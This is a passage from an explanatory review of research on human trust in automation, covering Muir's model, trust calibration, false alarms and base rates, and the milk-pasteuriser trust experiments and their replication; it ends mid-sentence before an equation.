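### Performance, process and purpose

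One reply is to interpret a machine's responsibility as the function its designer intended. The pump controller has no concern for the operator's interests, but its designers may have decided that it should protect the motor before the output. The operator can then be right or wrong about what the controller is for. Faith can also be based on knowledge of the design rather than on the machine's motives. An operator who knows that the designers planned for power failures has some reason to rely on the controller during one, even if she has never used it in that situation.

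John Lee and Moray generalized this idea in 1992 by renaming the bases of trust as performance, process and purpose. According to Jieun Lee, John Lee and Moray used Muir's questionnaire to develop these categories, and they did their work after Muir's but published it before Muir's articles of 1994 and 1996. This may be why credit for the scheme varies. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) attributes it to John Lee and See, who re-established the three bases in 2004 after surveying research on trust in several fields.

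Performance is what the machine does, including its current and past reliability. Process is how it works and whether an operator can understand it. Purpose is why its designers built it. Later researchers have also matched these bases with ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 as the bases of trust in organisations. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference of predictive process* presents the two schemes side by side and describes a questionnaire by Körber with items on performance, process and purpose.

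| Basis | A question about the pump controller | Muir's term, as Jieun Lee matches them | Term in Mayer and colleagues' model | What Körber's items cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Has it kept the flow at the set point? | Predictability | Ability | Competence and reliability |
| Process | How does it decide on the speed of the pump? | Dependability | Integrity | Understandability and predictability |
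| Purpose | What did its designers want it to do? | Faith | Benevolence | The developers' intention |

The new terms also change the structure of Muir's model. Predictability, dependability and faith were stages that an operator had to pass through in order. Lee and See treat performance, process and purpose as types of information that people need to keep their trust at an appropriate level, and an operator can get them in any order. She may read about a controller's purpose before it arrives, watch its performance for a month, and learn how it works only when a technician explains it after a breakdown. On this account, a new operator's trust could depend mostly on purpose, the counterpart of faith.

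Fiduciary responsibility means putting the other party's interests first, but a machine's designer may have put someone else's first. A controller built to save electricity may serve its purpose by keeping the flow lower than the operator wants. Even a well-intentioned design can fail if, for example, a controller meant to protect the motor has a faulty temperature sensor. An operator who knows only the purpose of a machine should therefore be cautious about relying on it.

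The new names also don't match the old ones exactly. Jieun Lee and the Chinese scale study both place predictability under performance, while Körber's questionnaire groups it with understandability under process. Both choices make sense, since an operator can predict a pump's behavior from its record or from knowing how its controller works. But an operator who has watched a pump for years without understanding it could rate it high on predictability and low on understandability, and Körber's questionnaire would combine those ratings into one "process" score.

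## Too much trust and too little: calibration, misuse and disuse

Muir's 1987 paper is about decision aids, computers that recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. If the user always follows or always ignores the recommendations, the two together decide no better than one of them would alone. Muir wanted designers to help people trust an aid as much as it deserves. Lee and See cite her paper as an early source for the idea of calibration.

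In its simplest form, the idea involves four cases, since an operator can trust or distrust a machine that is either good or poor. Trusting a good machine and distrusting a poor one are both correct. Trusting a poor machine is overtrust, and distrusting a good one is the opposite error. Lee and See use "distrust" only for this second error, when trust falls short of what the machine can do. Kelly and colleagues also use it for an operator's justified wariness of an unreliable system.

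Both errors seem to occur in real workplaces. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of their benefit. But trust is only one possible explanation for either case. The ship's crew may have had no clear sign that the system was failing.

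### What each error costs

Suppose an operator makes batches of a chemical and gets 90 out of every 100 right by hand. An automatic controller gets 95 right. She uses whichever method she expects to do better. Later, a fault cuts the controller's success rate to 70 out of 100. The table shows what happens before and after the fault if her belief about the controller is right or wrong.

| Batches the controller gets right | Batches she believes it gets right | Her choice | Result per 100 batches | Loss against the better choice |
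|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | Automatic | 95 | 0 |
| 95 | 80 | By hand | 90 | 5 |
| 70 | 95 | Automatic | 70 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 | By hand | 90 | 0 |

The loss from misplaced trust depends on the gap between the controller's performance and the operator's own. In this example, overtrust loses four times as many batches as distrust. But if the operator got just 72 batches right by hand, she would lose 23 batches by distrusting the good controller and only 2 by overtrusting the faulty one.

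The size of her mistake about the controller matters only if it changes her choice. She loses the same 5 batches whether she believes the good controller gets 60 batches right or 80. If she believes it gets 91 right, she is still wrong by 4 but loses nothing, because she leaves it in automatic. A designer who raised her estimate from 60 to 85 would make her much better calibrated but would save no batches.

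Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, start from the finding that people often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. In their theory, people compare how reliable an aid seems with how reliable they think they would be without it. The operator in the example could therefore judge the controller perfectly and still make the wrong choice, because she overrated her own reliability. Lee and Moray studied this judgment of one's own reliability as self-confidence.

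Lee and See caution that treating reliance as simply switching automation on or off is a simplification. The operator might, for example, leave the faulty controller in automatic and check each batch. If she could rescue 21 of the 30 batches it would otherwise spoil, she would finish with 91 good batches, one more than by hand.

The two errors also differ in how easily the operator can discover them. If she relies on the faulty controller, she will see 30 bad batches in 100 where she used to see 5, provided somebody tests the batches and tells her the results. If she distrusts the good controller and works by hand, she sees nothing that could change her mind, and her 90 good batches may even seem to confirm that she was right.

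### Trust that is too coarse

An operator's trust can be about right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See describe two further properties it needs, one of which is resolution, or how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if she rates it at 7 out of 10 when a controller gets 95 batches right, and at 6 after a fault reduces that to 70. Her trust falls, but perhaps not enough to make her take over.

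The other property is specificity, or how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine. For example, an operator may trust a pump far more than its gauge. Trust can also be specific to a time, changing when the machine does.

Measurement can hide such differences. Wischnewski (2023) surveyed studies that try to calibrate users' trust and found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude. Suppose two operators supervise the faulty controller, which gets 70 batches right. One believes it gets 95 right and the other believes 45. Their estimates average 70, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the crew was perfectly calibrated.

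### Muir's recommendations

Muir recommended four ways to calibrate users' trust in decision aids. Designers could make it easier for users to perceive how trustworthy the aid is, change the standard by which users judge it, improve users' ability to divide the work with it, or find and correct only the particular expectation that is wrong. The batch controller can illustrate all four if "using the aid" means leaving the controller in automatic.

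An operator who thinks the controller gets 80 batches right needs better evidence to change what she believes about it. A display could show her the controller's results over the last thousand batches, or an instructor could let her run it on batches whose outcome is already known.

Some experiments support giving users such information. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments in which Dzindolet and others gave university students an automated aid for combat identification, the task of telling friendly forces from enemy ones. The students did better when they knew when the aid was likely to make errors. Kelly and colleagues conclude that operators who understand when an aid is likely to fail are more likely to trust it appropriately. However, the students were not soldiers, and knowing when an aid fails may also help people do the task whether or not it changes their trust.

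But an operator may know that the controller gets 95 batches right and still reject it because she thinks a machine should get 99 right. More evidence about its performance will not help her, because the problem is her standard. She gets only 90 right by hand, so an instructor could ask her to compare the controller with the available alternative, her own work. A standard can also be too low, as when an operator accepts any machine that saves her effort.

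Dividing the work between the operator and the controller can produce better results than using one method for everything. Suppose that, of every 100 batches, 60 are thin liquids and 40 are thick. The controller gets 59 of the thin batches and 36 of the thick ones right, for a total of 95. The operator, working by hand, gets 52 thin and 38 thick batches right, for a total of 90. If she leaves the thin batches to the controller and does the thick ones herself, they get 97 right. She can do this only if she knows how the controller performs on each kind of liquid and has an easy way to switch between modes.

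Muir's advice to correct only the faulty expectation follows from her model, in which trust has several parts. An operator might judge the controller's everyday competence accurately but wrongly believe that it would let a tank overheat in a power cut. The operator would learn nothing new from its past results, but a demonstration of what it does when the power fails would address the doubt. The rest of the operator's trust would need no adjustment.

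Any of the four methods could lower trust if the machine performed poorly, so a designer must know how well the machine performs before choosing a method. A vendor who wants people to use the machine has a reason to overstate its performance.

### Why operators switch off alarms

An alarm is one of the simplest decision aids, since its only advice is that something may be wrong. It is also one that operators often ignore or disable. Robert Sorkin, a psychologist, published a short piece in 1988 called *Why are people turning off our alarms?*

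Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already analysed how a person and an alarm work together in automated factories, aircraft and power plant control rooms. An automatic subsystem compares current readings with what its designers expect in normal and abnormal conditions, and makes a preprogrammed decision about the state of the process. If it raises an alarm, the operator has to investigate and make her own decision.

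Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of deciding whether weak or noisy evidence indicates a real event. A pump, for instance, usually vibrates more when a bearing is failing, but a pump in good condition sometimes vibrates strongly too. A vibration alarm will therefore make some errors wherever an engineer sets its threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, which are failures that trigger no alarm, but produces more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

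Kelly and colleagues separate false alarms, which sound for no apparent reason, from nuisance alerts, which are correct but useless. For example, an air traffic controller who has already told one of two approaching aircraft to turn gains nothing from a warning about them. An engineer who tested only whether the warning was correct would count it as a success, even though the controller would find it distracting.

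The best threshold for the alarm alone may not be the best one for the alarm and the operator together. Suppose a sensitive alarm detects 99 of 100 faults but gives so many false alarms that the operator investigates only one alarm in ten. The operator will then find about 10 of the faults. If a less sensitive alarm detects 90 and the operator investigates every alarm, the operator will find all 90.

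False alarms can be a serious problem even when an alarm seems excellent, because faults are rare. Take an alarm that detects 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong. If there is a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, then 100,000 checks will give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
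| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true. The frequency of faults, 1 in 1,000, is the base rate. If it were 1 in 100, half of the alarms would be true. An engineer who tests the alarm on a bench with equal numbers of faulty and sound pumps will find that 99 per cent of its alarms are true, and may be puzzled when operators at the plant complain about false alarms.

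Better detection would hardly help, because even if the alarm caught every fault, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be true. Reducing false alarms from 1 per cent of normal checks to 0.1 per cent would make about half of all alarms true, but an engineer who did this by raising the threshold would have to accept more misses.

An operator who has learned that about ten alarms in eleven are false may be judging the alarm accurately rather than trusting it too little. Whether she should still investigate depends on how long the investigations take compared with how long an undiscovered fault would stop production. If each investigation takes 5 minutes, she will spend about 55 minutes for every real fault she finds. Ignoring the alarm is therefore disuse if an undiscovered fault would stop production for two hours, but not if it would stop production for half an hour.

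People seem to adjust to how often an alarm is right. Experiments published in 1995 by Getty, Bliss and their colleagues suggest that people react more slowly to alarms that are false more than half the time, or ignore them. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

The same alarm is very reliable when it is silent. In the table, a fault is present in only 1 of the 98,902 checks without an alarm. The operator therefore has good reason to attend to other work while the alarm is silent and little reason to respond quickly when it sounds.

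### Alarms that give a likelihood

One remedy is a likelihood alarm, which has several levels, each indicating a different probability that something is wrong. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it sounds the same when the evidence barely crosses the threshold as when a fault is almost certain.

In the example above, the 1,098 alarms might divide into 190 marked "probable", of which 90 are true, and 908 marked "possible", of which 9 are true. A "probable" alarm is right about 47 per cent of the time and a "possible" one about 1 per cent. The detector is no better, but the operator now has information that the simple alarm did not provide. She can respond at once to the "probable" alarms and leave the others until she has time.

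Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988. Their participants' main task was tracking, which means continually adjusting a control to follow a moving target. At the same time, they watched a display of four numbers and had to decide whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was.

The results showed that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between them. People also combined information from the displays with what they saw for themselves. Sorkin and colleagues found that the displays did not necessarily demand more attention, even though a more detailed alarm gives a busy operator more to interpret.

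*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports a later, less encouraging experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alerting system helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. An alert with three levels gave no benefit over one with two. The task was much closer to a particular job than deciding where four numbers came from, so the result is a reason for caution about putting likelihood alarms in cockpits. It does not rule out a benefit where false alarms are more common or the levels separate true alarms from false ones more sharply.

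In the same experiment, the pilots complied with the alerts less as false ones became more frequent, as the "cry wolf" effect would predict, but they performed better on their other task. The researchers concluded that systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance and that accepting more false alarms was somewhat justified. Four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. The alarm in the table above gives far more, with 999 false alarms for a single miss.

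Understanding an alarm's limits may also help. Kelly and colleagues use this to explain why air traffic controllers accepted the conflict alert described earlier. In their view, controllers will trust an imperfect tool as long as they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefit.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 review, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, of the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. They define one of these, "use", as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk can all influence this decision, but these factors affect one another, and individuals differ so much that any one operator's choice is hard to predict.

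Misuse, or overreliance, can bias decisions as well as cause the poor monitoring that complacency researchers study. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned summary of the review, describes two kinds of error that people, including experts, make when they rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for themselves. They may miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or they may follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

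Lee and See define misuse slightly differently, as relying on automation inappropriately after inadvertently violating one of its critical assumptions. The operator with the faulty controller fits both definitions because she assumes it still works as before. But someone who knows a machine's weaknesses and relies on it too much out of laziness fits only Parasuraman and Riley's definition.

Parasuraman and Riley's discussion of disuse draws more on 1980s research than the rest of their paper does. They write that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold did not consider the base rate. Sorkin and Woods had already analysed this problem, and Parasuraman and Riley place it in a much wider account of automation. They also discuss likelihood alarms as a way to increase operators' trust.

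Most earlier work had concentrated on the operator, though Bainbridge had criticised designers in 1983 for leaving people with tasks they do badly. Parasuraman and Riley gave this criticism a name by adding a fourth category, "abuse". It covers designers who automate functions, and managers who introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product, made up of whatever the designers did not automate.

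One of their examples is an aircraft sensor that detects whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight. It can stop a pilot from mistakenly using certain controls in the air. But if the sensor fails after landing, it may block those controls when the pilot needs them. A design that prevents one kind of pilot error can therefore introduce an error by the designer.

Managers can take the decision to use automation away from operators completely. The review's summary mentions a transit system whose policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision between trains. Drivers there could not have acted on even a perfect judgement of the automatic control, so better calibration would have made no difference unless managers also changed the policy.

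Abuse can also cause disuse and misuse. If a designer sets an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, operators will probably learn to ignore it. If a manager gives one operator more machines than she can check, she has to rely on some of them blindly. An investigator who looks only at the operator would record disuse in the first case and misuse in the second, and might recommend more training in both.

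In their summary, Parasuraman and Riley attributed all three problems to a mismatch between what designers, managers and operators expect of one another. They wanted operators to learn to make rational decisions about using automation. They also wanted designers to provide more feedback as they gave a machine more authority, and to base the operator's role on what people can do and are responsible for.

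Parasuraman and Riley went further and argued that operators should stay involved and in charge even where full automation could perform a function better, because only a person can hold fiduciary responsibility for safety. Muir had earlier applied the term "fiduciary responsibility" to machines.

The argument for leaving the operator in charge is weakest when events move very fast. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Toshiyuki Inagaki on emergencies in which an operator has no time to reconsider how far to trust the machine, let alone to take over. He argued that the automation must have the authority to act in those cases. A well-calibrated operator might agree to this in advance, but she could not correct the machine's mistakes during the emergency.

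It is also uncertain how far better calibration would change what operators do. Two studies in the 1997 review found no relationship between people's attitudes to automation and their reliance on it. But those were general attitudes, and an operator who likes automation may still distrust a particular controller. To find out whether her trust in that controller predicts how she uses it, a researcher would have to measure both while she works.

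## Measuring trust in a simulated milk plant

To test her model of trust, Bonnie Muir needed operators who could choose whether to use an automatic machine, and she needed to control when that machine went wrong. The experiments in her 1989 thesis used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Muir and Moray reported two of them in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996).

About three decades after the original work, Jieun Lee reprogrammed the plant from the published description and repeated the experiment with students in Japan. The settings below come from this later version, which follows the original design but probably doesn't match it in every number.

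### The plant and its faults

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump moves it through a heater to a three-way valve, which sorts it by temperature. In Jieun Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85 °C is pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste. Operators had to get as much milk as possible into the output vat while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the main vat ran dry, the plant shut down.

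Operators always ran the heater by hand, setting both the flow and the temperature of the steam. They could run the pump manually by typing in a target flow, or switch it to automatic mode, in which the computer matched the pump to the rate at which raw milk was arriving. The share of time an operator spent in automatic mode therefore measured reliance independently of anything the operator said.

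The researchers could introduce errors into the pump's control, its display or both. A control error made the pump deliver a different flow from the target, and a display error made the reading differ from the real flow. Control and display could each be correct, wrong by a constant proportion or wrong by a varying amount, which gave nine versions of the plant. Jieun Lee set the constant errors at 10 per cent too high. The variable control error was random, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so the pump was usually within 2 per cent of its target.

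If the target is 20 litres a second, the constant errors have these effects:

| Control | Display | Real flow | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Honest | 20 | 20 |
| 10 per cent high | Honest | 22 | 22 |
| Exact | 10 per cent high | 20 | 22 |
| 10 per cent high | 10 per cent high | 22 | 24.2 |

An operator who sees a reading of 22 cannot tell from the display whether the pump is running fast or the gauge is reading high, so she would have to watch the main vat. If raw milk arrives at 20 litres a second and the pump really removes 22, a vat of 500 litres will run dry in a little over four minutes, unless some of the milk comes back from the valve.

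### The questions after each run

After each run, operators answered questions by marking a 100-millimetre line, which gave each answer a score from 0 to 100. The left end meant "not at all" or "none at all", and the right end meant "extremely high". Jieun Lee translated the questions into Japanese. The table paraphrases most of them.

| Scale | What the operator had to judge |
|---|---|
| Competence | How far the pump performs its function properly and produces the flow requested |
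| Responsibility | How far it performs the task it was designed for and maintains the volume in the system |
| Predictability | How far one can predict its behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far one can count on it to do its job |
| Faith | How far it will cope with other states of the system in the future |
| Reliability | How similarly it responds to similar circumstances at different times |
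| Overall trust | How far the operator trusts the pump |

Operators also separately rated their trust in the pump's response and in its display. The researchers could then check whether a faulty display lowered trust in the display alone or in the rest of the pump as well.

### What lowered trust in the original experiments

According to Jieun Lee, six men took part in the original experiment, all from engineering. They trained for seven sessions and could earn a bonus. Their score was the percentage of milk leaving the main vat that ended up properly pasteurised, and they had to reach 80 per cent before they could go on. They averaged 97.3 per cent, so they had mastered the plant.

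Muir and Moray found that the operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Muir had expected this because a pump has no motive to neglect its duty. According to Jieun Lee, they concluded that competence and responsibility both contributed to trust and that ratings of the two were highly correlated.

Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. For example, a gauge might read 10 per cent high on a good pump, an error the operator could work around. Although the pump's output would not justify trusting it less, the operator could not be sure the fault would stay harmless. Good output may therefore not be enough for designers to win an operator's trust if the machine shows small faults.

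In Jieun Lee's summary of the original results, trust was highest with an exact pump, lower with a constant error and lowest with a variable error, and the order was the same for errors in the display. This is probably because operators can compensate for an error they can predict. An operator who has noticed that the pump delivers 10 per cent too much can set it to 18.2 litres a second to get 20, but she can't correct in this way for an error that changes from one setting to the next.

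Trust changed very little with practice, apart from what Muir and Moray call "a few notable exceptions". According to Jieun Lee's description of their results, trust rose over repeated runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when its error varied. Operators may have needed a few runs to learn the size of a constant error.

### How far distrust spread

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component. The distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other systems. For example, operators in the original experiment rated the three-way valve, and Jieun Lee reports that the researchers found no significant effect on those ratings.

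The table of readings above suggests that distrust spreads within a component for a sensible reason, rather than because one bad experience prejudices operators against the whole pump. Operators know the pump's real flow mainly through its display, so a wrong display can make a good pump look bad. An operator who asks for 20 and reads 22 has reason to doubt both the pump and the gauge until she finds out which is at fault, but the reading gives her no reason to doubt the valve.

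Jieun Lee later ran the task with engineering students, whose ratings also showed distrust spreading from the gauge to the pump. Their trust in the pump's control averaged about 81 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 69 when it had a variable error. The evidence that errors in control reduced trust in the display was weaker.

The limited spread of distrust is good news for a plant with many machines. If one bad gauge made operators distrust every controller, a manager would have to fix every small fault to keep any of the automation in use. But Muir's operators worked in a simulated plant with few parts, and they could tell the pump from the valve on the screen. Distrust might spread further in a larger plant, where operators may not know which components are independent.

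### Trust, use and monitoring

Operators' trust in the automation correlated strongly and positively with their use of it. Muir and Moray wrote that operators used automation they trusted but rejected it in favor of doing the work by hand when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray proposed that designers could use trust ratings, and the machine properties that affect them, to predict how operators would divide the work.

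The correlation alone does not show that trust came first. An operator who leaves the pump in automatic and gets a good score may trust it more afterwards, and one who always works by hand has few chances to find out that the automatic mode is good. The operators also seem to have used automatic mode little, on average 11.67 per cent of the time in Jieun Lee's figures.

Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. An operator who trusted the pump could reasonably spend more time on the heater, which had no automatic mode. Whether operators watched the pump too little depends on how often it failed and how serious a missed failure would have been.

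### Faith came first

Muir had predicted that an operator's overall trust would depend first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. To test this, the researchers examined which of the three scales best predicted overall trust at three points: the first training session, the last training session, and the final run on the fault-free plant.

The results came out in the opposite order. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability. This makes some sense for people who have to use a machine before they have seen how it behaves and can judge it by its record only later.

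Six people are very few for such a test, though. If two ratings have a correlation of 0.9 in a sample of six, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. One scale can therefore easily look like a much better predictor than another by chance, and a single operator who marked the faith line unusually high could have changed the scales' ranking. The finding still became one of the best-known results in the field, and Jieun Lee notes that nobody directly challenged it for three decades.

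### The replication

Jieun Lee recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba and trained them for between eight and seventeen sessions. Each then ran all nine versions of the plant four times. The students were warned that some plants might have equipment problems, but not told which ones. Three students let the main vat run dry, so the analysis covers only the other nine. Excluding them was reasonable but may have raised the average trust rating, since people whose plants had just failed probably had the least reason to trust the pump.

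In the nine students' ratings, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage, which supported neither Muir's prediction nor the original result. The table gives R-squared, the share of the variation in overall trust that each scale accounts for by itself, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of automatic mode | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
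| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Fault-free plant | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Faith was slightly ahead of predictability at first use, which weakly agrees with the original finding, but it was behind at every later stage. Each figure is based on nine people. The 0.42 for predictability at first use corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, and with so small a sample the true relationship could be anywhere from almost none to very strong. The evidence for dependability is stronger because it came first four times, although the ratings came from the same nine people each time.

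Responsibility also predicted trust better than competence did, with an R-squared of 0.76 over all the plants, against 0.62 for competence. (The thesis prints 0.58 for the model that could draw on both scales. This must be a slip, because adding a scale cannot make the prediction that much worse. The printed figure is 0.76 squared.) The two scales correlated at 0.79. These figures imply that both scales together would account for about 79 per cent of the variance in trust, only about 3 points more than responsibility alone.

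The only clear exception was the plant with a constant control error and a variable display error, where competence did slightly better. This plant was also the exception in the original experiment, but there it was the only one in which responsibility did better. Jieun Lee could not explain this, and with such small samples it may be due to chance.

Errors had less effect than in the original experiment. Overall trust averaged 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a variable display error, but errors in the pump's control did not significantly affect trust. This may be because the faults were harder for the students to see. Jieun Lee set the pump's usual flow at 20 litres a second, following sample values in the 1996 paper, although a picture of the original screen shows 80. A 10 per cent error is 2 litres a second at the lower rate and 8 at the higher. Nine of the twelve students said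 they had noticed errors, but they could not say how control errors differed from display errors.

The remade plant also confounded the type of error with its size, since a constant error was always 10 per cent and a variable control error was usually under 2 per cent. Students scored about 91 per cent with the constant control error and 95 per cent with the variable one, and their trust rose over the runs only with the variable error. This reversed the original pattern, perhaps only because the students minded a large error more than a small one.

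Trust still went with use, but much more weakly. Its correlation with time in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in that time. The thesis treats the 324 sets of ratings behind this figure as independent, although they came from only nine people. Three of the nine worked entirely by hand and three entirely in automatic. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between people, and the data from those six cannot show whether a person who loses trust in the pump switches it to manual.

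### Further attempts and possible reasons

Jieun Lee then repeated the task with twelve engineering students, six of them women, because Muir's operators had been engineers. Two of these students also let the plant crash. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at three of the four stages, and faith was the best predictor after the last training session. Trust and time in automatic mode were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The students had less practice than Muir's operators and only one run on each plant, so this second attempt was further from the original in those respects.

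*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020; printed in a journal in 2022) reports two experiments with the pasteurizer, the second with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith followed later. The results count against both Muir's prediction and the original finding. They add less independent evidence than they seem to, because Jieun Lee co-wrote the paper and the thesis draws partly on it for its results on engineering students.

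FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome of the 2021 version of Jieun Lee's first experiment as "failed". That is fair for the results on the order of the three bases and on competence versus responsibility, but too sweeping for the whole experiment, because trust again fell when the display was unreliable and again correlated, at least weakly, with use of the automation.

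Jieun Lee suggests that people may have changed since the original study. Automation was widespread by 2018, and the Japanese students used automatic mode for about 64 per cent of the time, much more than the original operators did. But the groups were so small, and some individuals' habits so extreme, that three or four people could account for most of the gap. Other explanations in the thesis include Japanese attitudes to trust and the difficulty of running the pump by hand, which may have made the students unsure of themselves. The new operators also received no bonus, so they had less to lose.

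The studies differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference changed the result, or whether there was a stable result to change. With only six operators in the 1980s, the order of faith, dependability and predictability could have arisen by chance, and nine operators in 2018 are too few to establish a new order. The safest reading is that experiments with this plant don't provide good support for the prediction of fixed stages.

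Professional operators may differ from both groups. Jieun Lee mentions a 2018 study by Balfe and colleagues in which predictability was among the important factors in rail operators' trust in their automation. Rail operators control real trains, so ignoring even a small irregularity could harm someone, which is not a risk for students in a simulation.

### What a trust rating measures

Dependability may have been the main predictor of trust because of how the questions were worded. Operators rated how far they could "count on" the pump and how far they trusted it, which many people would consider the same question. A high correlation between the two ratings would then show that operators answer consistently, but little about what trust consists of. Jieun Lee found that dependability was also the main predictor among 56 drivers in a simulated, partly automated car, using a questionnaire adapted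 from the same source. The similar results for such different machines could reflect something general about trust, or they could come from the wording.

Competence and responsibility have a similar problem. Operators rated competence by judging roughly whether the pump performed its function properly, and responsibility by judging whether it did the task it was designed to do. For Barber, responsibility was a duty to put other people's interests first, which the question does not cover. A pump that delivers the requested flow and keeps the vat at the correct level will score well on both scales. So when competence ranks higher in one experiment and responsibility in another, the results are weak evidence about whether people see machines as having duties. The difference may depend on whether operators paid more attention to the flow or to the vat.

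Operators may also form one general impression of the pump and mark every line in about the same place. Both teams compared the scales using regression, which gives unstable estimates of each scale's contribution when the scales rise and fall together. Jieun Lee found this problem with predictability and dependability at two of the four stages, so ran separate analyses. Dependability still came out ahead, but extra analysis cannot make people distinguish between questions that sound alike to them. A better test would ask questions whose answers should differ, for example by giving operators a pump that is wrong in a perfectly regular way, which should score high on predictability and low on competence.

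People also disagreed about what they were rating. Some of the engineering students took "the pump system" to mean the automatic controller or even the whole pasteurizer, and the experimenter had to tell them to think only of the pump. When asked what mattered most for their trust in it, seven of eleven named a high score and the other four named understanding how the system worked. A rating of 80 might therefore mean that production was going well or that the student understood the pump, depending on who gave it.

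The difference between trusting the pump and wanting its automatic mode is particularly clear in this group. The students said they trusted the pump in 75 of 90 cases, but they preferred the automatic controller in fewer than a third of the cases. These answers are consistent because the pump moves the milk in both modes, and an operator who sets the flow by hand still needs the pump to deliver it. But a researcher who took "I trust the pump" as a prediction of reliance on automation would have been wrong about most of these students.

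The ratings still fell when the researchers made the display unreliable, both in the original experiment and in Jieun Lee's two experiments. This is good evidence that an overall rating measures something real. The evidence that operators can separate it into competence, responsibility, predictability, dependability and faith is much weaker.

Muir had taken her terms from a sociologist and from psychologists who studied couples, and her operators could only rate what she asked about. Ashleigh (2002), in *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, instead began with the workers, studying control-room engineers from British gas and electricity networks. She found that they understood trust according to the setting they worked in and put more emphasis on making it observable. She therefore built her later questionnaires from the aspects of trust that mattered in this kind of work. A scale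 made for one control room may not suit another, however, which makes it harder to compare machines.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that a single rating captures trust at only one moment, so two people can give the same rating while their trust is changing in different ways. For example, one operator's rating may have fallen from 90 to 70 after a fault, while another's may have risen from 50 to 70. The first may be about to switch to manual, and the second may be about to hand the pump over to automatic control. Muir's operators rated their trust after every run, which is far better than asking once at the end, but if the pump failed and recovered within a run, they still gave only one rating for that run.

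## How trust changes after faults and when operators take manual control

Muir compared sound pumps with faulty ones. John Lee and Neville Moray wanted to know how trust changes when a sound pump develops a fault, and how long trust takes to recover. They used a version of the pasteurizer that processed orange juice. Only the pump had an automatic mode in Muir's plant, but Lee and Moray's operators could run two pumps and a heater either automatically or by hand. Lee and Moray published their first results in 1992, and Lee completed his thesis, which included four experiments, the same year.

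### Faults on trials 26 and 40

Operators in the first experiment ran the plant for 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that the operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the first ten trials were training, and the researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. The operators therefore had 25 trials of experience with a reliable plant before the first fault.

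A fault made a pump deliver more or less juice than the operator asked for. With a 15 per cent fault, for example, a request for 14 units would produce about 11.9 or 16.1. The error varied at random, and the percentage was its average size. Some faults were transient and others were continuous.

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly and fell sharply when it failed. John Lee reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. An operator who had just seen a fault trusted the plant less on the next trial, even if the pump was working again. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, call this lag in trust "inertia".

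### The equation for trust

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts each value of a quantity from its own earlier values and from other measurements. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print the 1992 equation with its coefficients. Lee, Moray and Victor Riley all reviewed their report, which was written for the US Air Force. With shorter symbols, the equation is

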